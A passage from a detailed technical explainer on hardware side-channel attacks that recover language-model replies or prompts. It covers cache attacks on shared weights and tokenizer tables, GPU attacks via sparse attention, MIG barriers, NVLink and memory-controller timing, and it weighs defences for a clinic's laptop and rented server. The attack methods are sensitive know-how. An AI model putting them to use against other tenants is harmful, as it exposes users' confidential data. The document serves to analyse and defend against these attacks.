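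Pageout+Reload also requires the attacker to remove from memory a page that several processes have mapped. Since 2020, when a process asks the Linux kernel to remove such a page, the kernel has skipped it, partly to prevent side channels. The 99.2% result therefore shows how much the pattern of expert pages could reveal, but the paper leaves unclear how an unrelated process would obtain that pattern on a current system.

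### Containers, virtual machines and static linking

Whether two workloads share pages depends on how the machine stores their files.

| Arrangement | Library code | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Two processes on one system | Shared if both map the same file | Shared if both map the same file |
| Containers from one image | Usually shared | Shared if the model is in the image or a common folder, and the server maps it |
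| Containers from unrelated images | Usually separate | Shared only through a common folder |
| Virtual machines | Separate, unless the hypervisor merges identical pages | Separate, unless the hypervisor merges identical pages |
| Statically linked server | Part of the program's own file | No change |

Containers can share files in memory even though their file systems are separate. An image consists of layers, and with Docker's usual storage method, all containers on a host that are built from the same layer read the same files through the host's page cache. Two customers who start from a hosting company's standard image could therefore share library pages without having any folder in common. If a container changes a file, it gets its own copy and stops sharing that file. Other storage methods may keep separate copies from the start.

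If each customer downloads a model into their own storage, their containers load the weights from separate files, even if they all use the same public model. A provider that saves disk space by offering everyone one read-only folder of popular models would create the shared pages that Gao and colleagues' attack requires. For the attack to work, the lookup would still have to take place on the CPU.

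Virtual machines have separate page caches, so they share pages only if the hypervisor merges them. Merging lets a server fit more virtual machines. Linux's version, Kernel Same-Page Merging, scans only memory that software has marked as suitable, and an administrator has to turn it on. VMware stopped merging pages between virtual machines by default after researchers showed that merging could leak data.

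Adiletta and Sunar include cloud servers among the possible targets, but their experiments had two processes reading one model file on the same system. Those experiments don't show that the attack works between virtual machines. For it to work on the clinic's rented server, the provider would have to merge pages across customers, and the neighbour would need a page identical to one of the clinic's. A confidential virtual machine prevents this merging because its encryption makes identical pages look different to the host.

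Adiletta and Sunar also suggest that a browser tab could spy on a local model. This attack would need merged pages and a way to clear the cache without the processor's flush instruction, which a web page can't use directly. Their experiments don't cover this case either.

Static linking copies a library's code into the program's own file, so other programs no longer share that code automatically. But an attacker who can open the file can still map it, as they could a shared library, and get the same physical pages. Static linking therefore ends the sharing only if the owner also prevents other accounts from reading the file.

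### Ending the sharing

An owner can set llama.cpp to copy the model into private memory instead of mapping it. Gao and colleagues measured a 17% loss in loading performance with this setting. Memory use rose by nearly 32% when they ran two or more copies of the model for different users. The clinic's laptop runs only one copy, so the main drawback there would be a slower start. The setting doesn't prevent the host from merging identical pages, and library code remains shared.

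File permissions can protect the model files without slowing the model. If Ollama runs under its own account and only that account can read the files, the document converter can't map them. This fails if the attacker's program runs under the same account as the server. Gao and colleagues propose a finer control that checks which program is requesting the shared pages, and note that current software for local models lacks it.

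Turning off page merging removes the remaining way for weights to be shared, but uses more memory. Adiletta and Sunar say this is generally not recommended because of the performance loss, yet conclude that such measures are probably necessary where several customers share a machine. If a provider's customers all run different models, few pages would be identical, so the loss should be small.

A provider can stop sharing library code by giving each customer a separate copy of the files or a separate virtual machine. Both use more memory, and with separate copies the provider also has to update each one after a security fix. On a personal computer, the owner would have to do this for every program that includes the tokenizer. Restricting who can read the model server's own libraries is simpler, but it again requires a separate account.

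Some proposed defences leave the pages shared and try to hide the signal. Intel's Cache Allocation Technology, which Gao and colleagues recommend for servers, reserves parts of the last-level cache for particular programs. It limits where a program can place new data, but the program can still quickly read lines in other parts, so partitioning alone doesn't reliably stop Flush+Reload while the page is shared.

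Adiletta and Sunar suggest reading extra rows of the embedding table to disguise the real ones. Extra reads at random times would resemble the false hits that Gao and colleagues' language model is already trained to remove. Reading the entire table for every token would completely hide which row the token uses, but for Llama 3.1 8B, with one byte per number, that means reading about 525 MB per token. A desktop computer that reads 50 GB per second would need roughly 10 milliseconds, about as long as Phi-3.5-mini took to generate a token in Gao and colleagues' test. Doing the lookup on the GPU avoids that delay and needs only enough GPU memory to hold the table.

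## Competition for the processor's caches

Even when the embedding lookup runs on the GPU, a model's replies can leak through the processor's caches, because the processor still converts each output token number back into text. The table used for this conversion is private, so an attacker can't use Flush+Reload on it, but can compete with the server for cache space. Weiss and colleagues reconstruct replies from the effects of that competition.

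### How programs collide without sharing data

A cache can't store a block of memory just anywhere. As Tromer, Osvik and Shamir explain in *Efficient Cache Attacks on AES, and Countermeasures* (2009), a typical cache has S sets, each with room for W lines of B bytes. The block of memory at address a can go only in set

⌊a / B⌋ mod S

The laptop used by Weiss and colleagues has a 32 KB level-1 data cache, divided into 64 sets of eight 64-byte lines. Every memory address maps to one of those sets. Two programs that use addresses in the same set can push each other's data out of the cache. The operating system stops them from reading each other's data but does much less to hide which sets each program uses.

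Prime+Probe turns these collisions into a measurement. *CacheZoom* (2017) describes three steps:

1. Prime: the attacker fills a cache set with its own data.
2. Wait: if the victim uses an address that belongs to the set, the processor removes at least one of the attacker's lines to make room.
3. Probe: the attacker reads its own data again and times this. A slow read means that the victim has probably used the set.

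A Prime+Probe attacker reads only its own memory, so file permissions and the barriers between processes don't stop it. The drawback is that the method identifies only a cache set, whereas Flush+Reload identifies a single line. Other programs on the core and the victim's unrelated work can also disturb the set. Rauscher, Fiedler and colleagues compared the two methods on an Intel server processor in *A Systematic Evaluation of Novel and Existing Cache Side Channels*. The gap between the "used" and "unused" timings was 78 clock cycles for Prime+Probe in the level-1 cache and 232 for Flush+Reload on the same core.

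An attacker can make up for noise by measuring the same secret repeatedly. Tromer and colleagues used Prime+Probe to recover the full AES key that protected a Linux disk, with 800 writes to the disk, 65 milliseconds of measurements and three seconds of analysis. Every write used the same key, so each measurement added evidence about it. A language model normally produces each token of a reply only once, so an eavesdropper gets one noisy measurement per token.

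### Why the attacker needs the same core

Each core has its own level-1 cache, so the attacker has to run on the victim's core to fill the cache the victim uses. Without SMT, the two programs could only take turns on that core. An operating system usually lets a program run for milliseconds at a time, while the table lookup takes microseconds. By the attacker's next turn, the server would probably have overwritten the traces of the lookup with other data.

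With SMT, the attacker and victim run on the same core at the same time. In 2005, Percival warned in *Cache Missing for Fun and Profit* that a malicious thread could exploit the caches it shares with another thread on the same core under Hyper-Threading, Intel's version of SMT. Weiss and colleagues assume that the attacker can find out which hardware thread is running the model server and move its own program to the other thread on that core. An ordinary program can ask the operating system for this without special rights.

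Weiss and colleagues found the last-level cache impractical for reading the token table, even though all the cores share it and Zhao and colleagues' attacks through it worked in a public cloud. Their laptop's last-level cache has 8,192 sets, 128 times as many as the level-1 cache, and each set takes longer to check. The table's entries are spread widely across the sets, so the attacker would have to check many of them within a few microseconds.

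Choosing the right addresses is also harder in the last-level cache. In the level-1 cache, the set depends only on an address's position within its 4 KB page, which a program can determine for its own memory. In the last-level cache, the set depends on the physical address, which the operating system hides from ordinary programs, and on functions that Intel doesn't publish.

Newer hardware also makes these attacks harder. In many older Intel processors, the last-level cache held a copy of everything in the cores' own caches, so removing a line from it also removed the line from the victim's core. Rauscher and colleagues found that this no longer works on two recent generations of Intel server processors. On these processors, an attacker on another core can observe only the victim's accesses that reach the last-level cache.

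### From a token number to a cache set

The attacker first uses Flush+Reload on the shared library code to learn when to measure. Weiss and colleagues detected 97.66% of 1.2 million simulated conversions this way, with no false alarms. After each detection, the attacker runs Prime+Probe on all 64 cache sets, producing a list of 64 timings called a trace. Measuring only around the lookup reduces interference from other activity.

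llama.cpp stores the table as an array with one entry of E bytes per token. If the array starts at the beginning of a page, the entry for token number r is in

set = ⌊(r × E mod 4096) / 64⌋ mod 64

Here, 4096 is the page size in bytes, the first 64 is the cache line size, and the last is the number of sets. Suppose each entry is 32 bytes. Token 100 starts at byte 3,200, and 3,200 / 64 = 50, so it falls in set 50. Token 228 starts at byte 7,296, which is 3,200 bytes into the second page, so it also falls in set 50. The pattern repeats every 128 tokens. A 32,000-token vocabulary therefore puts about 500 tokens in each set, and a 128,000-token vocabulary puts about 2,000.

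Hugging Face's tokenizer library uses a hash table instead, which scatters the entries in an order that can change each time the server starts. The formula doesn't apply there, but the attack still works because the attacker learns the positions by profiling.

Even a perfect measurement of the set would leave hundreds of possible tokens. When Weiss and colleagues trained a program to identify the token from a single trace, it was right less than 1% of the time.

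The attack recovers only replies, because the software uses a different lookup to turn a prompt into token numbers. The doctor's consultation notes leak only where the referral letter repeats them.

### Recovering the words from context

Suppose a reply contains the phrase "take two ... a day", and the missing token's set includes "tablets", "harbour" and "violin". Only "tablets" makes sense. A language model can make this kind of choice throughout a reply, because the processor converts the tokens in order and the attacker gets a clue about nearly every one.

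Weiss and colleagues sort the vocabulary into a few dozen groups of tokens with similar traces and give each group a symbol. They then turn the victim's reply into a sequence of symbols by replacing each trace with the symbol of the closest group, which was the right one about 75% of the time. Finally, they train Flan-T5-XL, a language model that converts one text into another, to translate these sequences into English.

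One copy of Flan-T5-XL reconstructs the first 32 tokens from the symbols alone. A second copy reconstructs the rest in blocks of up to 32 tokens, using the previous block as context. That context helps if the previous block is right, but a mistake about the subject can carry over into the next block.

A language model might produce a plausible reply without learning anything from the cache. To test for this, Weiss and colleagues put every token in the same group, so that the symbols no longer distinguished tokens. The success rate fell almost to zero, which is good evidence that the information comes from the cache measurements.

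Training took up to six hours for the first copy and four days for the second on a powerful workstation GPU. An attacker would probably run the training on another computer, and would therefore have to get the measurements off the victim's machine.

### How accurate the reconstructions are

Weiss and colleagues tested two models, Phi-3-mini with a 32,000-token vocabulary and Llama 3 with 128,000. They used general conversations (UltraChat), medical answers (ChatDoctor) and computer code (Code-Alpaca). The table shows how often the language model GPT-4.1-mini judged a reconstruction equivalent to the original. Each range covers four set-ups, a laptop and a desktop each running either llama.cpp or Hugging Face's software.

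| Text | Phi-3-mini, first 32 tokens | Phi-3-mini, full reply | Llama 3, first 32 tokens | Llama 3, full reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 55.2–61.6% | 84.0–87.4% | 25.5–44.5% | 56.7–74.8% |
| ChatDoctor | 63.9–84.7% | 90.1–92.9% | 34.2–51.9% | 59.8–81.2% |
| Code-Alpaca | 84.9–90.2% | 88.4–95.9% | 50.1–81.6% | 49.4–86.9% |

The test for "equivalent" was loose. For UltraChat, the judge had to answer yes if the reconstruction captured the "same topic, intent, structure, style, or key points" as the original. One reconstruction that passed had replaced fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome with cyanobacteria and fungi, and another had turned weight loss strategies into weight loss surgery. The instructions for medical text were stricter, but the judge still accepted a reconstruction that suggested an injury or a haemorrhage as well as the yeast infection in the original. Full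 replies may score higher than openings partly because a longer text gives the judge more chances to find a match.

No more than 1% of full replies matched exactly in any set-up for UltraChat or ChatDoctor. Openings matched exactly more often in some set-ups. With Phi-3-mini and llama.cpp, 36% of the medical openings did so on the laptop, but only 0.3% on the desktop. An attacker spying on the clinic's assistant would therefore be much more likely to learn what a letter is about than to get every name and dose right.

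Llama 3 did worse than Phi-3-mini in every matched comparison. Weiss and colleagues attribute this to its larger vocabulary, which puts four times as many tokens in each set. Each symbol therefore stands for more possible words, which leaves more ambiguity to resolve from context. They also suggest that medical answers and code are easier to reconstruct than general conversation because they use a narrower range of words.

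The explanation is plausible because both models' results come from the same texts. Weiss and colleagues recorded 50 traces for each token and matched them to existing replies, so the main difference between the two models was how they divide text into tokens. But this method leaves out some of the timing problems of a real conversation, and the attack was much less accurate against a live AI agent.

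Factors other than vocabulary also affect the success rate. For Llama 3 running on llama.cpp, the success rate on code was 49.4% on the laptop and 86.9% on the desktop, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that performance is consistent across hardware. The paper also gives about 78% as the lower end of its results for full medical replies, but its table includes one of 59.8%.

### Whether the attack needs fewer assumptions

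Weiss and colleagues present their attack as more widely applicable than earlier ones. It needs neither shared model weights nor a mixture-of-experts model, and it works even when the whole model is in GPU memory. These are real advantages, since every model that produces text must convert its output tokens.

In exchange, it needs SMT, a place on the victim's core, profiling and a server process that keeps running. Gao and colleagues' attack needs none of these, so the claim that it needs fewer assumptions is only partly right.

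It used to be safe to assume that an Intel computer had SMT. Weiss and colleagues count 638 Intel processors with it, released between 2015 and 2024 and ending with the 14th generation. According to TechSpot's *Intel is reversing course and bringing hyper-threading back to its server chips* (2026), Intel dropped Hyper-Threading, its version of SMT, with its Arrow Lake-S desktop processors in 2024. It had already limited the feature in 2021, when it began combining fast "performance" cores with smaller "efficiency" cores that lacked Hyper-Threading. On those hybrid processors, the attack works only while the server is running on a performance core.

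Intel confirmed in July 2026 that Hyper-Threading will return to its server processors in 2028, but didn't say whether it will return to personal computers. HotHardware's *Intel Confirms HyperThreading Returns Starting With Coral Rapids In 2028* calls a return to personal computers unlikely any time soon. Apple's own processors don't have SMT either. Many AMD processors do, but Weiss and colleagues tested only Intel models. The doctor's laptop probably meets the SMT condition if it has an Intel processor from 2020, but a new laptop may not.

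The lookup could leave similar traces on the clinic's rented server. But an attacker in another virtual machine normally shares no library code with the clinic that would reveal when a conversion begins. The attacker would also have to run on the same core at the same time, which the provider can prevent by never splitting a core between customers.

### Defences and their costs

Turning off SMT stops the attack because the attacker can no longer use the same core as the server at the same time. Weiss et al. and Rauscher et al. both put the performance loss at 25% to 35%, which may be too high for many personal computers. HotHardware reports a gain of up to 30% from Hyper-Threading on servers, but calls it a net loss on consumer processors with about ten cores, because most people rarely run work that benefits from it. An owner whose model runs mainly on a GPU might notice little difference.

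Linux offers a less drastic option called core scheduling, which leaves SMT on but lets programs share a core at the same time only if the administrator has put them in the same trusted group. The defence fails if the hostile plugin is in the same group as the model server.

Cache partitioning has limited promise here. Weiss and colleagues mention page colouring, in which the operating system gives programs physical pages that belong to different cache sets. This can separate programs in a large cache, but the level-1 cache in their experiments has 64 sets of 64-byte lines, so a single 4 KB page covers all of them. The attacker and the server can therefore both reach every set, however the system distributes its pages. Intel's Cache Allocation Technology doesn't divide the level-1 cache either.

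Researchers have also designed caches that make collisions unpredictable, such as *MIRAGE* (2020), but it protects the last-level cache against an attacker on a different core and would require new processors. Even a fully partitioned cache would leave other hardware shared under SMT. The TLBleed attack, from the Amsterdam security research group VUSec, showed that one hardware thread can learn about another's memory accesses through the TLB, which stores recent address translations.

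The model server could instead shuffle its token table while it runs. This would make the attacker's profile out of date, but the attacker could make a new one. Weiss and colleagues conclude that shuffling mainly makes the attack more laborious. Shuffling would be most useful if the server did it too often for the attacker to finish profiling.

Restarting the server has a similar effect but makes users wait while the model loads again. A nightly restart would still leave each day's letters exposed, because the attacker doesn't have to finish training before the server restarts. A program can profile the server, record the day's replies and send both sets of measurements to another computer, which can reconstruct the text later.

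The server could also hide the lookup by reading the whole token table every time, which would be much faster than doing the same with the embedding table. With 128,000 entries of 32 bytes, it would read about 4 MB, which takes less than 0.1 milliseconds at 50 GB per second. Weiss and colleagues don't discuss this option, although it appears fast enough for a laptop. Developers would also have to prevent leaks from long tokens, whose text may be stored outside the table, and from the code that later formats and displays the reply.

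## Sharing a GPU, or a server with several GPUs

A GPU has its own caches and TLB, and another program on the same GPU may be able to observe them much as it would a CPU's. Even a tenant on a different GPU in the same server shares some hardware with the victim. What an attacker can measure therefore depends on how the owner or cloud provider divides the GPUs.

### Five ways to divide GPUs between tenants

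NVIDIA's GPUs use time-slicing by default. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) explains that a scheduler inside the GPU gives each program a short turn. The programs have separate memory addresses and can't read each other's data, but they share the caches, TLB and arithmetic units. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an attack called Leaky DNN, which used delays when the GPU switched between programs to work out the structure of a neural network. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) also exploits time-slicing.

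NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs run on one GPU at the same time. On current GPUs, each program has its own address space, but a serious fault in one can stop the others. By default, MPS accepts programs from only one user account at a time, so it suits cooperating programs from one owner better than programs from customers who don't trust each other.

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) lets an administrator split one GPU's hardware into up to four or seven instances, depending on the GPU model. Each instance has its own arithmetic units, memory controllers and part of the L2 cache, the large cache that normally serves the whole GPU. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA claims that workloads in different instances don't interfere with each other in the L2 cache.

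Virtual GPUs let several virtual machines use one physical GPU. Each virtual machine has a fixed share of the GPU's memory, but the virtual machines usually take turns on the arithmetic units unless the provider combines virtual GPUs with MIG. Jin, Guo and Zhang applied Prime+Probe to the TLB of a virtualized NVIDIA GPU in *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (2026) and demonstrated two attacks from one virtual machine on another. A hypervisor is therefore not enough to stop leaks between tenants who share a GPU.

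A provider can also give each tenant one or more whole GPUs. Tenants then share nothing inside a GPU, but they still share the rest of the server.

| Arrangement | What each tenant has to itself | What tenants still share |
|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Memory addresses, and the arithmetic units during its turn | Caches, TLB and total memory capacity |
| MPS | Memory addresses | Caches, TLB, memory bandwidth and the effects of some crashes |
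| MIG | Arithmetic units, part of the L2 cache, memory and its controllers | The PCIe connection to the processor and, on the older Ampere generation, part of the TLB |
| Virtual GPUs without MIG | A virtual machine and a fixed share of GPU memory | Caches, TLB, and the arithmetic units in turn |
| Whole GPUs | Everything inside the GPU | The server's main memory and, on some servers, direct links between GPUs |

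On the clinic's laptop, the document converter and Ollama would share the GPU through time-slicing by default. The clinic's rented server has four whole GPUs.

### Who may read the performance counters

An attacker who can read a GPU's performance counters can use them, instead of small delays, to infer a victim's activity. NVIDIA's drivers have reserved most of these counters for administrators by default since 2019, after researchers used them to spy on other programs. An administrator can still give every user access, which is convenient on a workstation where people tune their own software.

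The default stops an ordinary user from carrying out Ding and colleagues' attack, which uses GPU counters. It doesn't stop a cloud customer who is the administrator of their own virtual machine, but a customer who rents a whole GPU can normally read only that GPU's counters.

*NVBleed* reports that NVIDIA makes an exception to the default by letting ordinary users read counters for traffic on NVLink, its direct connection between GPUs. An operator who has restricted the other counters may still be exposing these.

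Restricting counters also doesn't remove the activity they record. Researchers can use counters on their own machine to learn how one program affects another, then look for a way to detect the same effect by timing. Gu and colleagues did this with MIG, and Song and colleagues relied on timing alone.

### How sparse attention exposes the text

In attention, a model processes a token by comparing it with the keys of earlier tokens and combining their values according to relevance. With full attention, the model reads the entire KV cache at every step, so which memory pages it reads doesn't depend on what the text means. Sparse attention saves time on long prompts by reading only the entries that seem most relevant, which vary with the text.

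Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) turned this dependence into a side channel in *SPARLEAK*. In one example, a model using sparse attention selected 10% of the tokens in a prompt of about 2,000. When the researchers changed the illness in the user's question from obesity to asthma, the selected tokens were concentrated in different parts of the same system prompt. The selection pattern also differed between output tokens, even ones as similar as "health" and "healthy".

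The attacker runs a spy program on the victim's GPU and monitors the pages that hold the system prompt's part of the KV cache. During prefill, it uses a cache technique from Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *INVALIDATE+COMPARE*, that works without a timer. The spy fills parts of the L2 cache that compete with the victim's pages, then checks how much of its own data the GPU has replaced. For N pages, this produces N estimates of how heavily the model used each page:

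(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ), with n = N

During decode, the spy uses the TLB instead. For each victim page, it has a page of its own whose address translation competes for the same place in the TLB. If reading its own page becomes slow, the model has probably used the victim's page. The result for output token t is a row of zeros and ones:

(b₁ₜ, b₂ₜ, …, bₙₜ), where bᵢₜ = 1 if the model seems to have used page i

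A page holds entries for several tokens, so these measurements don't show which token the model selected. Chen and colleagues use two regularities to estimate this. During prefill, a heavily used page usually contains a few tokens that the model selects very often. During decode, selected tokens tend to be close together. Trained classifiers then use the estimated patterns to infer facts about the question or identify the words of the reply.

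### What SparLeak's success rates mean

On average, the attack correctly inferred an attribute of the user's query in 90.9% of cases and recovered 87.3% of the tokens in replies. These averages cover three models with seven or eight billion parameters, three kinds of sparse attention, and medical, financial and legal text. All the tests ran on one type of GPU, the NVIDIA L20.

Accuracy varied widely around the average for queries. The attacker identified the patient's blood type, from eight possibilities, in 55.2% of queries to Llama 3 8B with one form of sparse attention and 99.8% with another. For illnesses, with 60 possibilities, accuracy ranged from 80.5% to 98.8%. Chen and colleagues made the medical queries by inserting the attributes into templates, so the queries were probably easier to classify than a doctor's own notes.

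To reconstruct replies, the attacker collects likely tokens for a particular task before the attack, and the classifier can choose only from these. A rare surname or drug missing from the set cannot appear in the reconstruction. Common words make up much of any reply, so some guesses from a short list would be right even without a side channel. The 87.3% result therefore reflects both what leaks from the GPU and what the attacker already knows about the subject.

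SparLeak also requires the victim to use the same, publicly known system prompt for every request. The model server must keep that prompt's KV entries in the same memory, because the attacker has to find competing cache and TLB entries in advance. These conditions are realistic for an application built from a public template and served by a long-running program with prefix caching. A secret or frequently changing system prompt would remove the attacker's reference point.

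The attacker doesn't need a copy of the model, although having one makes preparation easier. Without a copy, the spy watched the target while sending it chosen questions, and the success rates were 91.0% for queries and 86.7% for replies. With a copy, profiling took about an hour for queries and 13 to 20 hours for replies. The spy normally slowed the victim by 1–6%, which few users would notice.

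Even with this preparation, the attack needs both programs to share an unpartitioned GPU. The clinic's rented server does not meet this condition as long as no other customer can run a program on its four GPUs. The laptop does, but most models that people run with llama.cpp use full attention, so SparLeak has no selective reads to observe.

Operators who use sparse attention can replace some of the selected tokens with random ones, but this makes the replies worse. With 30% replaced, the attack's average success rate against Llama 3 8B fell from 90.1% to 72.7%. The model's score on ROUGE, which measures how closely its replies match reference answers, fell from 0.48 to 0.16. Returning to full attention would remove the signal but slow the processing of long prompts.

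### Whether SparLeak needs special permission

Chen and colleagues say that their attacker needs no privileged counters. This is consistent with the two main measurements, in which the attacker checks only what has happened to its own data and address translations.

But the spy also has to know when prefill ends and decode begins. Chen and colleagues describe finding this point with Nsight Systems, an NVIDIA profiling tool that records when programs do work on the GPU, and report that they could use it without administrator rights on their machine. A real attacker may not be able to do the same, because Nsight Systems normally traces a program that the user starts through it, whereas the victim's server is already running and may belong to someone else.

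The paper treats the profiler as optional because prefill produces a short burst of activity and decode a regular rhythm, and both appear in the cache and TLB measurements. An attacker could plausibly use these patterns instead of the profiler, but the paper gives no separate success rate for doing so. The claim that the attack works without privileges therefore has weaker support than the two averages might suggest.

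### A signal that crosses MIG partitions

MIG prevents the L2 competition that SparLeak exploits during prefill. Gu and colleagues tested this on an NVIDIA H100 and found that ordinary reads and writes in one instance never pushed data out of another instance's L2 cache. When a program closed its connection to the GPU, the hardware emptied every instance's L2 cache, but most programs close that connection only when they finish.

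They nevertheless found another way for activity to cross the partition, through memory barriers. A memory barrier is an instruction that makes a program's earlier memory operations finish before later ones start. When a program in one instance issued barriers continuously, NVIDIA's profiler recorded up to 194,000 of them in another instance, where it normally counted fewer than 1,000. This is probably because a barrier triggers work in every part of the L2 cache, including the parts belonging to other tenants.

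On the H100, a barrier also occurs whenever a program starts a new routine on the GPU, such as a matrix multiplication, so the victim doesn't have to issue barriers deliberately. GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small language model, started about 19,000 routines while answering one request.

An ordinary tenant normally can't use the profiler, so Gu and colleagues looked for the effect in the timing of memory operations. One kind of read took about 0.7% longer on average while another instance was starting routines, and the difference was consistent enough that an attacker could detect it just by timing its own reads.

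As a covert channel, this effect can carry up to 1.57 kilobits per second. Gu and colleagues calculate the capacity C from the raw transmission rate R and the share e of bits that arrive wrong:

C = R × (1 − H(e)), with H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

If half the bits are wrong, H(e) is 1 and the receiver learns nothing. At the maximum capacity, a 256-bit key would take less than 0.2 seconds to send. Two other busy workloads on the GPU reduced the capacity to as little as 0.77 kilobits per second.

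An attacker can also learn about a victim who isn't cooperating. Different models start their routines in different patterns, which a classifier used to identify the model from a list of 20 with an F1 score of 94.3% (F1 penalises both missed and false identifications). Prefill and decode also have different patterns, so the attacker can measure the length of each. For GPT-Neo replies of 30 to 100 tokens, the attacker determined the exact number of tokens 97.4% of the time.

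An attacker can use these measurements to guess the type of task, but not to recover any words. A long prompt with a short reply suggests a summary, while a short prompt with a long reply suggests that the user asked for new text. The attacker could perhaps tell whether the clinic's assistant was summarising a consultation or drafting a letter, but not who the summary or letter was for.

The token counts are also reliable only if the victim handles one request at a time. A busy server processes several together, so the attacker can't match each count to a request. Gu and colleagues argue that MIG customers are more likely to have light workloads, which is reasonable because a small part of a GPU has little room for large batches. They ran all their tests on their own machines, not on a public cloud.

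The attack also depends on the hardware generation. It worked on the H200 too, but the attack on language models failed on the older A100 and A30, where starting a routine doesn't trigger barriers that reach other instances. Two cooperating programs could still communicate on those older GPUs. NVIDIA told Gu and colleagues that its newer Blackwell GPUs have stronger isolation, which weakens the signal, but gave no details of a fix for the H100's generation. NVIDIA also plans to combine MIG with its confidential mode, but Gu and colleagues couldn't test that combination because the driver wasn't available.

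A tenant could rent a second instance and use it to issue barriers at random, hiding the real pattern. Developers could also combine many short routines into a few long ones, but this takes a lot of work when a model relies on NVIDIA's closed libraries. Renting a whole GPU avoids the problem without changing the software.

Earlier attacks on MIG depended on resources that it didn't divide. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) describes a covert channel through the last level of the TLB. Gu and colleagues report that the TLB could also reveal which image-recognition model a victim used, but only while the model was loading. They add that NVIDIA says it has fixed this on the H100's generation. Attacks through the PCIe connection require the victim to move a lot of data between the CPU and GPU, which a model that fits in GPU memory rarely does. *PAGE404* (2026) cites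 another attack, Migraine, which exploits competition between MIG instances when the GPU handles page faults (requests for pages that aren't currently available to it).

### Direct links between GPUs

A model too large for one GPU has to run on several, which exchange intermediate results for every token. NVLink carries this traffic directly between GPUs. If different tenants' GPUs share the same links, giving each tenant a whole GPU no longer isolates the tenants completely.

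*Spy in the GPU-box* (2022) showed that an attacker on one GPU could observe the L2 cache of another. The attacker reads memory on the remote GPU through the link between them, so its data competes with the victim's for space in that GPU's cache. A provider can prevent this by blocking one customer's GPU from accessing memory on another's. According to *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, the H100 should also make the attack harder, partly because its 50 MB L2 cache takes more work to fill and monitor.

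The attacker in *NVBleed* works from a separate virtual machine and uses NVLink counters to see how much traffic passes and when, without needing access to the victim's memory. The clinic's model runs across four GPUs, so it produces NVLink traffic whenever it answers. If another tenant shares the links or the switches between those GPUs, that tenant might be able to tell from the timing of the traffic when the model is working and for how long.

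Jain and colleagues consider a more serious possibility, in which a tenant's GPU reads data directly from another GPU on the same NVLink network. They take this scenario from earlier work and don't demonstrate it themselves. They point out that NVIDIA's confidential mode encrypts NVLink traffic but not the contents of GPU memory, which it protects with access controls. Encrypting the traffic would not by itself hide its amount or timing.

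### Two GPUs and one memory controller

Song and colleagues' attack works between GPUs that have no direct link. Each GPU can read and write the server's main memory through a memory controller, which also handles requests from the processor. If two GPUs use the same controller, heavy traffic from one can delay the other. The attacker repeatedly reads its own block of main memory from its GPU and times the reads.

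The victim's traffic includes address lookups as well as data. A unit called the IOMMU translates the addresses that a GPU uses and checks that the GPU may access the corresponding pages. It keeps recent translations in a small cache and looks up others in tables in main memory. Writing to many different pages therefore causes many lookups, which add to the load on the controller.

Song and colleagues varied one condition at a time to find the source of the delay.

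| Change | Effect on the attacker's reads |
|---|---|
| The victim writes at the same speed, but to many pages instead of a few | About 80 nanoseconds slower |
| The administrator turns off IOMMU translation | The signal disappears, then returns when translation is on again |
| The victim uses the attacker's memory controller | 336 nanoseconds slower |
| The victim uses the other memory controller in the server | 0.3 nanoseconds slower |

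The comparison between controllers is the best evidence for where the interference happens. Song and colleagues repeated it with the attacker on the other controller and got the same pattern, which rules out an inactive victim GPU as the explanation. An ordinary CPU program also produced the signal once its data no longer fit in the processor's cache and it had to read main memory, so the delay can't depend on something inside the victim's GPU.

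The role of the IOMMU is less certain. The two GPUs used separate IOMMUs, so they weren't competing for one translation cache. The delay depends on the number of pages, which fits the idea that table lookups cause it, but nobody measured the lookups directly. Song and colleagues could test the effect of turning off translation on only one of their three machines, and turning it off also changes other parts of the data path.

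### What the delays reveal about a reply

A model that doesn't fit in GPU memory can keep some of its weights or working data in main memory. It then writes to main memory as it generates text, and the attacker's reads stay slow until it finishes. Song and colleagues used the duration to estimate the length of each reply, and report a Spearman correlation of 0.99 with the true lengths. This measure compares two rankings:

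ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / (n(n² − 1))

Here, n is the number of replies, and dᵢ is the difference between reply i's rank by true length and its rank by estimated length. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical. The attacker can thus be very good at telling which of two replies is longer without knowing their exact token counts.

The 0.99 correlation comes from a favourable test in which the researchers fixed the length of each reply, and it excludes runs in which the attacker couldn't tell where one request ended and the next began. When the model could end its own replies, the correlation fell to 0.71–0.80. Sorting replies into short, medium and long generally worked no better than a simpler estimate based on how busy the victim was. The attack also found nothing on a production system built with vLLM that wrote to main memory only in short bursts.

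Refusals are often shorter than answers, so the duration can also reveal whether a model declined a request. The best result, from 44 prompts to a model with only half a billion parameters, was a balanced accuracy of 0.955. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates for refusals and for answers, and guessing would give about 0.5. A 14-billion-parameter model gave 0.65 and 0.82 in the two runs where the attacker could separate the requests. The method failed against Mistral 7B because the model rarely refused and wrote full-length replies to the prompts it was expected to decline.

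The clinic's rented server is a poor target if its weights and KV cache fit in the memory of its four GPUs, because running the model then shouldn't require writing much data to main memory. A customer who rents a single cheaper GPU and keeps part of a large model in main memory is more exposed.

### Separating tenants by memory controller

A provider can prevent this leak by giving tenants who don't trust each other separate memory controllers. The provider has to place both a tenant's GPU and the memory it uses on that tenant's side of the server, since a virtual machine with a GPU on one side could otherwise use memory on the other.

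The number of controllers limits how many tenants a provider can separate. Song and colleagues' test server had two processors, each with its own controller, and six GPUs. If six customers each rented one GPU, some would have to share a controller. The researchers didn't measure how much hardware the restriction would leave unused or how much it would slow access to memory.

A victim who can't choose their placement could instead keep the number of pages they use constant. When the victim always used at least 256 MiB of main memory, even an attacker who retrained on the new measurements could no longer tell small transfers from large ones. The victim has to maintain the extra traffic, and the effect on a real service's speed is unknown.

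Placement could be simple for the clinic, because many eight-GPU servers have two processors with four GPUs attached to each. If the provider gave the clinic all four GPUs on one processor, along with that processor's memory, a neighbour on the other processor would use a different controller. The clinic can ask for this, but the provider has to enforce it.

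## Leftover data and induced bit flips in GPU memory

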